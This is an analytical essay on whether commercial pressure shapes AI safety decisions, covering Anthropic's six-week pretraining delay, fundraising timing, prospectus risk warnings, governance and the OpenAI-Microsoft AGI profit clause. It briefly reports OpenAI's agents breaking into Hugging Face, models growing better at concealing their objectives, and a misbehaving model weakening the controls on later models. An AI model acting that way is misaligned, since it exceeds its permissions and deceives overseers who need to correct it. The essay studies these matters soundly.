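Safety and commercial interest partly aligned. Businesses don't want an AI agent that deceives them or does things they never asked for. OpenAI also had legal reasons for caution, because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and California later sued over the attack. A model whose danger customers could not notice would be a harder test of OpenAI's priorities.

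### A delay of six weeks, or of two to three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks and gave two main reasons for it, which were to protect the model better against theft and to improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it.

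Amodei called Anthropic's announced six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so pretraining can use what the researchers have learned when it starts. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates this effect.

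Both numbers can be right because they measure different delays. Anthropic delays one step in making one model by six weeks, and could lose sales if a rival gets ahead. That would delay the arrival of dangerous AI by two to three days. The six-week delay could also do more good if the company uses it to make its models much harder to steal, a benefit that Lifland's estimate of timing doesn't measure.

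Anthropic's other promise, which may matter more, is an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for such waiting periods assume that the company keeps to them until AI can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Later arrival of fully automated AI research | Later arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work |
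|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The waiting period delays progress repeatedly because each AI model helps build the next, while the pretraining delay happens once. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and the group that built it wants AI companies to pause much sooner and for longer.

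Readers on the forum LessWrong were divided on how much Anthropic had given up. In comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would use the computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Moving researchers uses up time that a company could have spent on its products, while an announcement of a delay is easy to repeat.

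The delay went further than Anthropic's earlier statements. According to Fortune (2026), the company had said in June that it would support a pause only if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Amodei still rejects a general pause.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. It probably works better for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a safety report, than for private decisions about testing.

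In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some recruits cite a safety practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws rivals into a faster race for capabilities while encouraging them to copy its safety practices. If even the best safety practices are still inadequate, as he believes, a company that speeds up both capabilities and the spread of those practices may leave everyone worse off.

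### Decisions and fundraising

If financial pressure drives these decisions, we would expect companies to relax their safety rules before they raise money and become more careful afterwards. The table lists the main decisions, each alongside a major financial event at the same company.

| Decision | Financial event |
|---|---|
| OpenAI squeezes GPT-4o testing, May 2024 | Raises $6.6bn in October |
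| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals, 15 April 2025 | Announces a $40bn round on 31 March |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, 24 February 2026 | Announces a $30bn round on 12 February |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Raises $65bn in May |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with filters, 9 June 2026 | Submits a draft share prospectus on 1 June |
| Anthropic announces its training delay, 30 November 2026 | Shares begin trading on 19 November |

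Four of the six decisions came within three weeks after a financial event, but this is weak evidence of a link because the companies raise money so often. In 2026 Anthropic closed two large private rounds, submitted a draft prospectus (announced on 1 June; Anthropic, 2026), published the full one in October and sold shares in November. More than half of the days from 1 January to 5 December fell within thirty days of one of these events, so a decision made on a random day would probably fall near one.

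The timing only partly fits the hypothesis. Both companies loosened their written policies just after raising money, when they had less need to please new investors. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before its May round. In February it had also refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them. Neither decision kept Anthropic from raising money in May.

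The training delay fits much better. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and announced the delay eleven days after trading began. By then the delay could no longer lower the offering price, and the company had plenty of cash to cover lost sales. On the other hand, Amodei had publicly urged the industry in September to slow down, so buyers knew his views. They still paid $83 a share, above the planned range, for a company valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

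It is unclear from the announcement when Anthropic made the decision, which Amodei described as recent. Pretraining would otherwise have started in November, the month of the sale. If the company decided before selling the shares, the sale did not stop it from slowing down, though buyers may not have known about the delay. If it decided afterwards, the money may have made the delay easier.

### What Anthropic told its investors

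*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic used 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to describe risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic's risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) argues that this shows a conflict that could worsen as shareholders press the company to beat its competitors.

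Lawyers write prospectus warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so they list almost everything that could go wrong, likely or not. Anthropic's statement to investors that its success depends on having the best models is more informative, because it describes how the company thinks it makes money. That statement describes a contest in the sense used in the race models.

Automated research makes this contest faster and harder to supervise. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, "including our safety research", according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A model that behaved badly in this work could weaken the systems the company uses to control later models. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which could make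 their alignment harder to measure. People would then need more time to check the models, while automation lets the company build new ones faster.

Anthropic's filing also illustrates the hazard externality. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Shareholders can lose at most what they invested, so other people would bear the rest.

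Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus is too mild. In his view, the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A month later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and announced a delay that did not depend on other companies delaying too. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, Anthropic stressed its willingness to make sacrifices more to the public than to the people buying its shares.

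### Shareholders, founders and creditors

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection against shareholders who want more speed. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so someone harmed by an unsafe model could not sue the company for breaching it.

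Control of the votes probably matters more. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. A special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As long as the founders stay united, new shareholders can't outvote them or replace the board. The protection depends heavily on what the founders want. Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a good governance body but not a safety body.

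Creditors and suppliers have a different kind of power from shareholders. The founders can ignore a shareholder who complains about a six-week delay, but they still have to pay the cloud provider. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment regardless of demand. Mills reports that missing some of these obligations could put the company in default on others and force it to repay debts early. Because the contracts assume strong sales, a revenue forecast could put pressure on safety long after the company made it. A company that fell behind on its payments would find it costly to keep a finished model off the market.

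### When $100 billion of profit meant AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once tied the definition of AGI to profit. Under their agreements, Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, would lose its rights to new technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as achieved when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum that its earliest investors could receive.

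As reported, the contract required only that the systems be capable of earning the specified profits. A credible profit projection could therefore have helped OpenAI argue that it had reached AGI, while Microsoft would have had a reason to dispute it. No other known contract comes as close to letting a market forecast directly affect who controls advanced AI.

The clause probably had little effect on safety effort. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, so it was far from the profit threshold. Crossing the threshold would have changed who could use the technology without requiring any safety test. The definition gave OpenAI a reason to reach large profits sooner, but the company already had many other reasons to do so.

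In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced this arrangement. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then. These changes greatly reduced what either company could gain from arguing over the definition of AGI.

### Rivals and market forecasts as motives

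OpenAI's framework refers to other developers' releases, and Anthropic's policy refers to what happens if rivals don't pause. Kaplan and Amodei both described a race, while Leike blamed a focus on products. None of these explanations mentions a forecast of the AI market. Anthropic's prospectus values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion and discusses safety pressures, but it attributes those pressures to the need for the best models.

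This silence is weak evidence that market expectations don't matter. A company that says it weakened a safety rule because of careless rivals can present itself as responsible, but citing expected profits would make it look greedy and might help someone sue it. Expected sales are also part of the reason rivals matter. Without the prospect of very large sales, investors would not have funded so many competitors, and OpenAI would have had less reason to rush a launch to get ahead of Google's conference.

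But some companies might race even without a large market. Dearnaley gave an example in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if someone else does. A company that believed this about itself would not stop while its rivals continued, even if it expected to earn nothing. His numbers are illustrative, and a company's belief that it is safer than its rivals may be sincere but is also convenient.

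To separate these motives, researchers would need a case in which a company's commercial expectations changed while its rivals stayed the same. OpenAI's disappointing revenue in late 2026 may be one. If lower expectations reduce the pressure to hurry, its testing periods should get longer, but a company short of money could also cut them further. Internal budgets and launch plans would be more useful evidence than public statements, and the lawsuits against OpenAI may make some of them public.
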